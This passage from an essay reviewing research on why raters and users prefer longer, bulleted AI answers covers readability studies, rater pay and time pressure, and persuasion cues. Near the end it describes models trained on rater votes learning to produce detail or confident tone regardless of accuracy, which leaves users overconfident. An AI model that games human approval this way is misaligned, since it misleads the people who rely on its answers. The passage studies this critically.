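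Readers of the table scored 0.39 standard deviations higher, so a random table reader would outscore a random prose reader about 61 times in 100. When participants answered from memory about six weeks later, the advantage was only 0.12 standard deviations, or about 53 times in 100. The pattern held at all levels of education and skill with numbers. The table evidently helped people find and compare facts on the page much more than it helped them remember those facts, but a person with a question often only needs to find the fact.

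Tables don't always help. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a 2021 review, covers three comparisons of a table with prose. On the outlook for breast cancer, 60% of table readers and 61% of prose readers answered correctly. For prostate cancer, the figures were 61% and 64%. Table readers did clearly better only on ear infections, at 85% to 72%, possibly because they had to compare outcomes with and without antibiotics, and columns make that easy.

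The gains can be much larger when a table saves readers from searching a long document. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a 2022 review, describes a small trial in which some readers of a medical review also received a table of its main findings. Among readers with the table, 93% correctly stated the risk for untreated patients, compared with 44% of those without it. For treated patients, the figures were 87% and 11%. Adding a table makes a document longer, so this result supports fuller answers when the addition organizes what is already there. Two other studies in the review found no significant difference between formats.

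Evidence on bullet points is thinner. *Consumer understanding of climate targets is low and hard to improve*, from September 2026, compared several ways of explaining climate targets. People who saw bullet points averaged 4.8 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 3.7 for those who saw a fuller information text and 3.0 for a control group. But the bullet points did no better than the information text on a measure of unprompted understanding, and they did not reduce misconceptions. They may therefore help people recognize a right answer without helping them explain it. The bulleted version was also more concise, so its layout may not fully explain even the higher multiple-choice scores.

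More visual structure can also make text harder to understand. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, a 2023 review of electronic consent forms for medical research, cites a study by Perrault and Keating which found that ordinary text with line spacing, bold type and bullets could improve comprehension compared with a bulleted flowchart.

Researchers have tested the effect of length using paper consent forms. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, describe the usual forms as long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade level, and blame them for poor comprehension. Yet *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* reports that in START, a trial of HIV treatment, comprehension and satisfaction were neither better nor worse with a shorter, less complex form than with the standard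 one. Some earlier studies had found an advantage for shorter or simpler forms. Those cited in *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* also lowered the reading level, in one case from the 16th grade to the sixth, so they can't isolate the effect of length. START deserves more weight because it was the largest randomized study of consent forms up to that time.

Readers' own opinions are an unreliable guide to these effects. In Brick and colleagues' study, people who read the table understood more and found it more engaging than those who read the prose, but they did not feel better informed. Méndez and Such's *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) tested five privacy policy formats with 454 people. They found an animated version that unfolded as they scrolled clearer and more engaging than plain text, but understood about the same amount.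 *Comparison of blogshots with plain language summaries of Cochrane systematic reviews* tested very short summaries of medical research against longer ones with 238 people. Readers of the short summaries averaged 7.0 correct answers out of 8 and readers of the longer ones 6.5, but the two groups liked what they read equally well.

### Readability scores and connected arguments

Trials take time, so writers often check a text with a readability formula instead. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, one of the most common, estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

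grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Readability scores can help flag complex writing. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that AI-written articles scored as more complex than human-written ones. Simpler wording can also greatly improve understanding. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (September 2026), participants answered 82% of questions correctly after reading medical reports that ChatGPT had simplified, compared with 62% after reading the originals.

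But a formula of this kind counts only words, sentences and syllables, so shuffling the sentences doesn't change the grade. Splitting every 24-word sentence into two of 12 lowers the grade by almost five years of school, even if the writer has to delete "because" or "although". Software that counts each bullet as a sentence also rates a list as easier than a paragraph with the same words.

Reading time is a more direct measure of effort, but it can also mislead. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on eye-tracking data and used it to predict reading times for 496 articles by people and AI rewrites of them. The rewrites tended to be shorter, and their predicted total reading time was 1.2% lower. But predicted time per word was 1.6% higher, partly because the rewrites used longer and rarer words. A shorter text therefore isn't always easier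 to read. These times are also only predictions, and even measured times wouldn't show whether readers understood the text.

Some Dutch schoolbooks look easier to read than they are. *Short sentences, easy to read?*, by Evers-Vermeul, describes Jentine Land's survey of 126 texts for students in pre-vocational education. In 69% of the texts, each sentence began on a new line, and only 22% of the sentences contained connecting words such as "because" or "but". Publishers told Land that short sentences on separate lines looked simple and would be easier to read. But when Land tested 13- and 14-year-olds, they understood such texts less well than continuous prose with connecting words.

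That comparison changes the layout and the wording together. In *Connectives and layout as processing signals*, Van Silfhout, Evers-Vermeul and colleagues (2014) varied both and tracked students' eye movements. Connecting words sped up reading, especially in continuous text, and starting each sentence on a new line slowed it down. In *Establishing coherence in schoolbook texts* (2014), connecting words helped all students answer questions that required linking sentences. On tasks that tested understanding of the whole text, pre-university students didn't need connecting words when the layout was continuous.

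Evers-Vermeul's own experiment suggests that connecting words matter more than line breaks, at least for beginning readers. In a test of 213 Dutch seven- and eight-year-olds, connecting words raised the average score by about 0.6 points out of 8, while layout had no significant effect. The children still rated the continuous texts as easier, another case in which readers' impressions differed from their test scores.

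A similar loss can occur when a writer turns an argument into bullets. For example, a writer might advise, "Interest rates have fallen, so a new mortgage would cost you less each month, but the penalty for leaving your current one equals two years of savings, so switch only if you will stay longer than that." Bullets reading "lower interest rates", "exit penalty" and "length of stay" would cover the same topics, but the reader would have to work out how they affect each other, and the advice about when to switch would be missing. A list of symptoms or ingredients doesn't carry this risk, because its items don't depend on one another. A careful writer can also keep "but" and "so" inside the bullets, although the line breaks may still slow the reader.

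The Dutch studies make this harm plausible, but they tested children and teenagers on separate lines of text, not adults on bulleted lists. There appear to be no experiments that give adults the same argument as prose and as a list. Such experiments would also be a good way to test why raters like lists. The sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues suits a list well because it covers three separate benefits of exercise. If people choose lists because lists help them, they should prefer lists less, or even prefer prose, when each point depends on the one before.

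## The case that rating conditions produce the preference

A rater may also choose a list for reasons unrelated to how well it suits the content. Suppose a platform pays 75 cents for each pair of answers. A rater who spends three minutes on each pair earns $15 an hour. Taking six minutes to check a doubtful claim cuts that rate to $7.50, while deciding in one minute raises it to $45. Checking also brings no reward if nobody at the platform knows which answer was right.

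Length and layout take almost no time to judge, so raters in a hurry can choose an answer based on them without a view on whether lists help. If every pair has the same time limit, raters also have the least time per word when the answers are long.

People also take such shortcuts for reasons other than hurry. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick set out a theory of satisficing in surveys. To answer a question well, a person has to work out what it means, search their memory, form a judgment and match it to one of the options. People who satisfice either go through these steps carelessly or skip the searching and judging and pick any option that looks reasonable. Krosnick argued that this becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the person's ability and motivation fall. All three conditions can apply to a rater comparing AI answers, who may have to read two long texts on an unfamiliar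 subject, written in reply to someone else's question.

According to the theory, people who answer without making a judgment may follow a cue in the question, for example by agreeing with whatever statement it contains, or may choose at random. Raters who choose at random add noise to the data, but raters who use length as a cue and consistently pick the longer answer create an apparent preference for length.

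*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) supports the idea that people take shortcuts when they are hurried. In an experiment, people played doctors who prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by following a set of rules, sometimes with an AI recommendation on the screen. Among 316 participants, those working against a timer relied too heavily on recommendations they saw before deciding, more so than on other kinds of help. The researchers did not find this pattern among people without a timer.

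In an earlier experiment with 159 people, those who had worked under a timer behaved much the same way after the researchers removed it. If raters do the same, relaxing a time limit may not change their votes immediately. But the experiments don't show that hurried people favor lists, because a recommended medicine is a complete answer that a hurried person can accept, while a bulleted list is only a hint about quality.

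### Time limits, pay and expertise

In 2023, workers at two Google contractors who rated answers from Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, told Bloomberg that they sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. They could judge some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, and their guidelines read, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, workers had to assess Bard's advice on doses of a blood pressure drug.

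A rater who reads 250 words a minute can read 750 words in three minutes, with no time left to check them. For comparison, the seven raters in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) took a median of 5.2 minutes to read a pair of 450-word stories and score them on six qualities. Speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, though. One of the seven was unusually fast but was a professional reader who kept a steady pace, and leaving out their scores did not shift the results abnormally.

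More recent accounts describe similar pressure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, or for its competitors. Outlier timed its workers with an on-screen timer. When the time for a task ran out, they could abandon it and stop earning or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, they received nothing if they hadn't finished by the end of the permitted overtime. A former contractor sued Scale AI in California in December 2024, alleging, among other things, unpaid training and too little time for tasks. These are one side's claims, but they match what the interviewees said.

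*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the labor union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Some had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Both organizations campaign on these workers' behalf, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey also covers data work in general, only some of which involves comparing AI answers.

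In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) described a job that included reviewing AI output. The platform measured performance by the time spent on each task and reassigned tasks that took too long. Salomons, who had previously supervised government staff and told them to double-check their work, "had to rush those tasks". This is one person's experience, but it suggests that such rules continued after Bard.

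Some raters also have to judge answers on subjects they don't know. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Contractors rating Gemini could once skip questions that needed expertise they didn't have. According to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), new rules told them to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge instead of skipping these questions. Someone who can't tell whether a proof is valid can still see that it has clear headings. Google responded that raters also give feedback on style and format. If a company asks for that feedback, a vote for the better-formatted answer may be what it wanted rather than a shortcut.

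Other AI training work is slow and well paid. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering expert questions that took about two hours each. 科技迷M's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) also describes tasks that took several hours at Mercor, a company that sells AI training data. But these people wrote model answers or standards for judging them, so their conditions are weak evidence about those of people who compare answers.

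Pay also varies widely between platforms. On December 4, 2026, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the hourly rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work, according to *The AI Training Rate Card*, an analysis of US listings by the job board AITraining.jobs. Some preference datasets may therefore come from people with three minutes per task, but we can't assume that all of them do.

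Hurried workers can also use AI to compare answers for them. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI in their work (recounted in Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, 2026). They had used it to complete evaluation tasks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). Using AI this way could add to the preference for length in the ratings even if no human rater shared it, because automatic judges can favor long answers more than people do, as GPT-4o did in Wen and colleagues' Chinese data.

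### Decline over a session or project

Irregular work can lead people to rate for too long at a stretch. The feature on Mercor follows a worker it calls Katya, whose first project ended without warning. One Sunday evening she was offered a second, this time evaluating chatbot conversations. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

The most detailed evidence of decline comes from a different task. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to categorize. They worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets over roughly ten weeks. The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

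kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels and chance agreement of one in five, this corresponds to two students agreeing about 94% of the time at the start and 68% at the end. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clear for two of the three students. The researchers consider longer runs a sign of labeling without much thought.

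Tiredness is only one possible reason for the drop. The later batches coincided with tests and end-of-term deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those labeled more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people working at the same time are in a similar frame of mind. The students may also have conferred, although they were supposed to work independently. They sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet to under nine, but the sharpest fall in agreement came after most of that change, and fast labels were no more likely to conflict than slow ones. Three people are too few to show how common any of this is.

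More importantly, this kind of autopilot would not produce a preference for lists. The equivalent in a pairwise comparison is always pressing "left", and if the platform places the answers at random, a rater who does that chooses the list half the time. For fatigue to explain the preference, tired raters would still have to look at the answers just closely enough to notice which one has the list.

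*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) provides only weak evidence that rating quality declines over time. It reports that the quality of either-or choices between AI answers fell by 0.08 per hour, but it doesn't explain the scale where it gives that figure, and only five raters made those choices.

Arena's volunteers can stop whenever they like, and there is little sign that they became less attentive during 2024. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change over that period. If voters had started choosing at random, the stronger model's share of decisive votes would have moved toward 50%. That share fell in 2023, when there were few votes, but averaged 66.5% in 2024 with no trend. The change over the 2024 data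 had a margin of error of ±1.9 percentage points, small enough to rule out a rise in random voting of more than about 12% of votes. This test is less able to detect a rise in votes for the longer answer, because those votes would still favor the stronger model whenever it wrote more.

### Flipping a coin and following a cue

Researchers often model careless rating as random choice. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), for instance, a rater who isn't committed to a comparison picks each answer with a probability of one half. Careless raters of this kind can only weaken a preference. If a share r of votes is random, and attentive raters choose the longer answer with probability a, its win rate is:

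win rate = (1 − r) × a + r × 0.5

Random votes pull a win rate toward 50%. If attentive raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time and a fifth of all votes are random, the longer answer wins 66% of the time. Dubois and colleagues' crowd workers chose longer answers 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time. If a fifth of their votes were random, the rest must have favored longer answers 65% of the time and lists about 74% of the time. Random carelessness would therefore mean that people like these features more than the raw figures suggest.

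In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones. Of the three models they tracked, one rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. Rankings can be fragile even when nobody votes carelessly. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing as few as 0.003% of the votes can change them. But unstable rankings don't explain why raters consistently prefer one kind of answer.

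To create a preference that attentive raters don't have, careless votes must lean the same way. Let f be the share of votes that blindly follow length, and assume that all other votes split evenly:

win rate = f + (1 − f) × 0.5, so f = 2 × win rate − 1

For longer answers to win 62% of comparisons, f, the share of votes that go to them automatically, must be 24%. In 100 comparisons, the longer answer gets those 24 votes and half of the other 76, for a total of 62. For answers with lists, a 69% win rate requires 38 automatic votes in every 100. Adding raters who choose at random doesn't lower either requirement, because their votes split evenly, as the attentive raters' votes do.

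If careless raters always follow the cue, the required share of them is f = (win rate − a) / (1 − a), where a is again the win rate among attentive raters. The required share is larger if careless raters notice the cue but follow it only 80% of the time.

| Assumption | Share needed for length (62%) | Share needed for lists (69%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive raters split evenly | 24% | 38% |
| Attentive raters choose the feature 56% of the time | 14% | 30% |
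| Attentive raters choose the feature 60% of the time | 5% | 23% |
| Attentive raters split evenly, and careless ones follow the cue 80% of the time | 40% | 63% |

These percentages don't measure how many raters are lazy. The formula divides votes into blind and attentive, but a slight preference for lists among all raters could produce the same totals. Someone who reads both answers and finds them about equally good may lean toward the one with the list. If every rater did this to a similar degree, lists could win 69% of comparisons without any blind votes. That would be an effect of rating conditions only if the preference weakened when raters had more time or a better reason to care.

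### Whether that many votes could follow a cue

No one has a good estimate of how many votes are careless, and Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate the share on open sites such as Arena. Disagreement between raters doesn't show how many are careless either, because careful raters also disagree. The researchers gave four motivated computer science students unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions. The students' agreement, measured with another version of kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across the models and qualities they judged, so it was sometimes worse than chance. Removing votes that disagree with the majority would therefore discard many careful ones.

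Quality checks give a rough idea of how often raters are obviously careless. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study that discarded 151 of 972 judgments, about 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. Some of the discarded judgments were not careless, but a person can also pass an attention check and still choose the longer answer out of habit.

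Ten participants in that study repeated some of their comparisons three days later and favored the same answer 68% of the time. A rater who always chose the longer answer would have repeated every choice. If all other choices were random and matched half the time, at most 36% of votes could have followed a consistent cue like length. The true share is probably much lower, because people with genuine preferences also repeat their choices. But there were only 75 repeated comparisons, and raters could also call the answers about the same, so random choices might not match half the time. The result is therefore consistent with the 24% needed to explain the preference for length and doesn't firmly exclude the 38% needed for lists.

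Dubois and colleagues' selection test required raters to agree with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. If the researchers favored longer answers about as often as the crowd did, someone who always chose the longer one would have agreed with them only about 62% of the time and failed. Raters who passed but still relied on length or layout therefore probably did so only for some pairs and read most of them. Tired or hurried people might well do this, and a short selection test would rarely catch them.

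The best evidence that a superficial cue can affect so many votes comes from compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French Ministry of Culture. To reduce costs in 2026, the site sometimes replied to a repeated question with a stored answer from the same model. It chose at random whether to show visitors a stored answer, which appeared almost at once (median 0.3 seconds), or a new one, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it (median 4.3 seconds). Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?* that stored answers won only 22% of their 474 decisive votes against new ones. If visitors would otherwise have split evenly, the difference in how the text appeared must have decided 56% of the votes, well above the 38% needed for lists.

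The wording of the answers can't explain this. The site had decisive votes on 265 texts under both kinds of display, and the same texts won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call an instant answer superficial or incorrect and less likely to call it complete. So when a study asks raters to justify their choices, a rater may sincerely give a reason about content for a vote that depended on presentation.

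The penalty for appearing all at once was about 48 percentage points when the answers averaged more than 1,500 characters and 19 points when they averaged under 300. It was therefore not confined to trivial questions, although many of the repeated questions were simple, such as the capital of France, and even a weak cue can decide the vote when both answers are correct. Visitors may have taken the gradual display as a sign of effort, or they may have read that answer as it appeared and skimmed the other. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

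The visitors to compar:IA were not paid or timed, however. Their votes make it plausible that a cue could account for a 62% or even a 69% win rate, but they also show that people can follow cues without the pay and time limits that critics of rating work blame. The result is at least as consistent with a shortcut that raters and end users share as with an effect of those conditions.

The explanation based on rating conditions has a bigger problem with lists. The raters whom Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited did at most three comparisons per study and had to justify each choice in writing, yet they still chose the structured version an estimated 70% to 77% of the time. By the same formula, the explanation requires that they blindly followed layout in 40% to 54% of their votes. Shorter sessions and required justifications should have lowered that share below the 38% needed for the crowd workers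 of 2023, but there is no sign that they did. Instructions to consider formatting may have raised it, but then the raters were doing what the researchers had asked.

The explanation fits the evidence on length better, since the same raters gave the longer version no more than about half of their votes. The professionals in Wen and colleagues' study, who had about 12 minutes for each task, were also nearly indifferent to length. We would expect these results if the 62% came from raters in a hurry. But the longer rewritten answers mostly added words rather than information, which could also explain why the raters who saw them didn't favor the extra length.

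## The case that attentive raters and users share the same mistaken shortcuts

The compar:IA votes suggest that superficial cues can sway even people who have no deadline or financial incentive to rush. Users may rely on cues such as length, polish and visible effort more than raters do, because users mostly ask questions they can't answer themselves.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

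*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025) tests length most directly. In its experiment on length, 179 people from Prolific each saw 40 questions with an AI system's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some got multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and others got trivia.

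The AI system chose its answer first and then explained it at one of three lengths. The shortest version gave only the answer and how sure the system was, in about nine words. The short version added a brief reason and typically totaled 24 to 34 words, and the long version typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Since the answer was already fixed, the length of the explanation gave no information about whether the answer was right.

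People's confidence rose with each increase in length. Comparing long explanations with short ones gave a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the results were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it didn't. To test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, and a Bayes factor of about four favored no real difference.

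The task was harder than ordinary use because the researchers also varied whether the system wrote that it was "sure" or "not sure", regardless of whether it was right. But in a separate experiment, 122 people who read the systems' normal explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones. The systems' internal probabilities, which people couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

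Judging by their pay, these participants had about 40 minutes for 40 multiple-choice questions and 25 minutes for 40 trivia questions, enough time to read a 100-word explanation. They also noticed the wording, since "I am not sure" sharply lowered their confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, people who thought they knew a subject well judged the answers no better than others did. However, everyone earned a flat fee, and the researchers suspect that people processed the explanations shallowly. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a personal stake in being right would have made people more careful.

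In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from an AI system called Theta, a task closer to ordinary use. Sometimes Theta gave only an answer, and sometimes it added an explanation of up to 180 words. The table shows the results when Theta gave no links to sources.

| | Right answer, no explanation | Right answer, explained | Wrong answer, no explanation | Wrong answer, explained |
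|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave the same answer as Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| People likely to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

People agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong. They also raised the ratings of its justifications by almost the same amount in both cases, so a satisfaction survey would have shown a large improvement even when Theta was wrong.

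Participants did notice some problems. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, more than two thirds of South Americans supposedly lived in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. About 70% of people went along with the contradictory explanations, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. Links to sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers, from 78% to 68% when there was no explanation. So people can correct a first impression if they see a reason to, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link to look for one.

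### Experts who catch errors and still prefer length

An older study, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), separates tolerance of errors from the preference for length. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in twelve ways that differed in length, accuracy and quality of English, and Wu and Aji edited the answers by hand where it had not followed instructions. They recruited 377 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, who spent about two minutes on each comparison. The ratings below use the chess scale.

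| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. The 55-point gap means the long answer would win about 58 times in 100, counting a tie as half a win. The errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Experts rated the short correct answers higher and would have chosen the long, wrong answer only about 31 times in 100.

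But when neither answer contained an error, the experts liked length just as much as the crowd workers did. The ratings imply that experts would prefer the 100-word answer to the 50-word one about 68 times in 100, and crowd workers about 67. This preference could be sensible, because the longer answer had room for more advice and the scoring criteria mentioned the level of detail. The experts' ratings are harder to defend on accuracy, which Wu and Aji asked about separately. Although both answers were free of errors, the ratings imply that experts would pick the longer one as more accurate about 69 times in 100.

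The experts made only 200 comparisons across all twelve kinds of answer, so their ratings are imprecise. Still, more time and education made raters much less tolerant of errors but apparently no less fond of length, which is what we would expect if careful people share the shortcut.

A confident tone can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told AI models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. One group of Prolific workers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than the models' ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left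 less room for mistakes.

In an earlier part of the study, workers passed more than 97% of the attention checks, which suggests that they weren't choosing at random. But each check only required them to give a low rating to an answer that belonged to a different question, which they could spot at a glance. They also rated those answers as less factual, although a true statement is still true when it appears under the wrong question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then affects how they rate each quality.

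### Length as a learned rule

Psychologists studied similar effects long before AI chat systems existed. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) proposed that people are persuaded either by thinking through the arguments or by cues around them, such as who is speaking. Surface cues generally matter less to people who care about the outcome. For example, *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann) found that strong arguments in a magazine advertisement made more difference to students who were highly involved with the product, while celebrity endorsers made more difference to the other students.

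This research supports the rival explanation based on rating conditions less than it first seems to, because raters with a stake in an answer may not look past its length as they would a celebrity endorsement. Longer text often contains more reasons. In an experiment reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), people who expected to discuss the topic later were swayed more by six arguments than by two, while the speaker's likability had no effect on them.

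Motivation also doesn't help people who lack the knowledge to judge what they read. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) had 120 students read an interview in which a speaker made three arguments against protecting the environment. The arguments averaged about 160 words for some students and about 80 for others, but contained essentially the same information. The students had already listed what they knew about the subject and what they had done about it.

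The longer version moved opinions about 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale among students who had listed the least, but only about 0.1 points further among those who had listed the most. This difference in the effect of length fell short of statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. A later experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, found no significant overall effect of giving people nine arguments instead of three.

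Wood and colleagues suggest that people who have found longer messages to be stronger may learn a general rule that length implies strength. The rule may also affect people who know the subject. Students rated the speaker as more expert after reading the longer version, and there was no significant evidence that only the least knowledgeable did so. Judging an AI answer may be more like rating a speaker's expertise than like changing one's opinion. If so, knowledge would offer less protection than the opinion results suggest.

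These students each read only one version, as did the people in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, who mostly rejected the wordier answer, saw both versions side by side and could easily notice that one took longer to make the same point. An end user usually sees only one answer. If the side-by-side comparison explains the difference, padding would impress end users more than it impresses raters, which is the opposite of what the explanation based on rating conditions predicts.

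### Visible effort and ease of reading

People may also value an answer for the work that seems to have gone into it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen and colleagues review earlier research on this tendency, known as the effort heuristic. People rated a poem or painting more highly when told it had taken longer to make. Users of simulated travel and dating websites valued the service more when they could watch it work, even though the results were the same.

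Another explanation is that people may mistake how easily they can take in a text, known as processing fluency, for a quality of its content. The two explanations predict opposite effects of length, because a long answer looks like it took more work but is harder to get through. For lists, fluency is the more natural explanation. If it is right, the preference is only partly a mistake, since an answer that is easier to read does save the reader some effort, but readers would be wrong to conclude that it is also more accurate.

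The compar:IA data can be used to test whether people favor an answer just because it takes longer to arrive. Busy providers sometimes delivered answers more slowly than usual for their model and length. Across 80,205 votes, slower answers did no better. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points, whereas doubling its length was associated with a gain of about 10 points. Doubling the wait also made visitors 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. Users of ordinary ChatGPT were similarly less likely to continue after slow replies.

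So people did not reward the wait itself, even though they penalized answers that appeared all at once. The penalty shrank but remained when both answers appeared all at once, so it didn't come only from the contrast with another answer still being written.

Chen and colleagues propose a test of whether effort or fluency explains the penalty. Participants would all see the same answer at the same pace, but half would be told that software sets the speed. That information should weaken the penalty if perceived effort causes it, but it shouldn't make the text harder to read.

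These studies varied length, explanations, tone and display, but none reformatted a paragraph as a list. The closest evidence on formatting comes from *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, which analyzed votes on pairs of answers with similar meanings. The way an answer presented its information predicted votes in two of the three datasets, and richness of information predicted them in a different pair of the three. These results don't show whether presentation misled anyone, so the case for a shared mistake is much weaker for lists than for length.

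### When a cue is reasonable

Relying on a cue isn't necessarily a mistake. A reader who can't check an answer has to go by something, and a long, orderly answer from a human expert usually did take knowledge to write. How much a cue is worth depends on how often it accompanies good and bad answers:

P(good, given the cue) = p × g / (p × g + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the share of all answers that are good, g is the share of good answers that have the cue, and b is the share of bad answers that have it. Suppose half of all answers are good, and 80% of good answers and 40% of bad answers are detailed. A detailed answer then has a 67% chance of being good, so it is reasonable for a reader with limited information to prefer it.

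Now suppose that a developer trains a model on the choices of such readers, and it learns to write detailed answers whether or not it has reliable information about the subject. If 95% of good answers and 90% of bad ones are now detailed, the chance that a detailed answer is good falls to 51%. Readers who trust detail as much as before will overestimate that chance by 16 percentage points, even though the same habit used to serve them well.

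This reply is a serious objection to the experiments. Steyvers and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues told models to produce the cue regardless of quality, so their results show how people behave when a cue is unreliable, but not how often it is unreliable in ordinary use. Some cues may still be informative. Hosking and colleagues checked answers written in complex language and found fewer factual errors in them. The workers' error counts did not reflect this, so the workers would have done better to trust that cue more.

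Even if this reply is right, relying on a cue is sometimes a mistake. Someone who can't judge the content may reasonably prefer a longer answer, but someone who has just read that ten cups of coffee a day will relieve stress has better evidence on the page. When that evidence takes seconds to use, going by length is a mistake even if longer answers are usually better. Cues can also mislead without coming from training, since a user can ask for a longer answer and a company can instruct its model to sound confident.

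Readers could learn that a cue has stopped working, but only if they find out which answers were wrong. Someone who asked how to fix a dripping tap will know by the end of the afternoon whether the answer worked, but someone who asked about the causes of a war may never find out that the answer was wrong, and so will have no reason to trust long answers any less.

### Testing whether a cue has become less reliable

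A researcher could test whether length is becoming a less useful cue to correctness by putting the same questions to successive versions of a model, many times each, and having experts judge which answers are correct. For questions where a version gave both right and wrong answers, the researcher would calculate how often a right answer was longer than a wrong one. If that figure fell from 65% to 50% over several versions, length would no longer help identify the correct answer. Comparing answers to the same question matters because hard questions may draw both longer answers and more errors.

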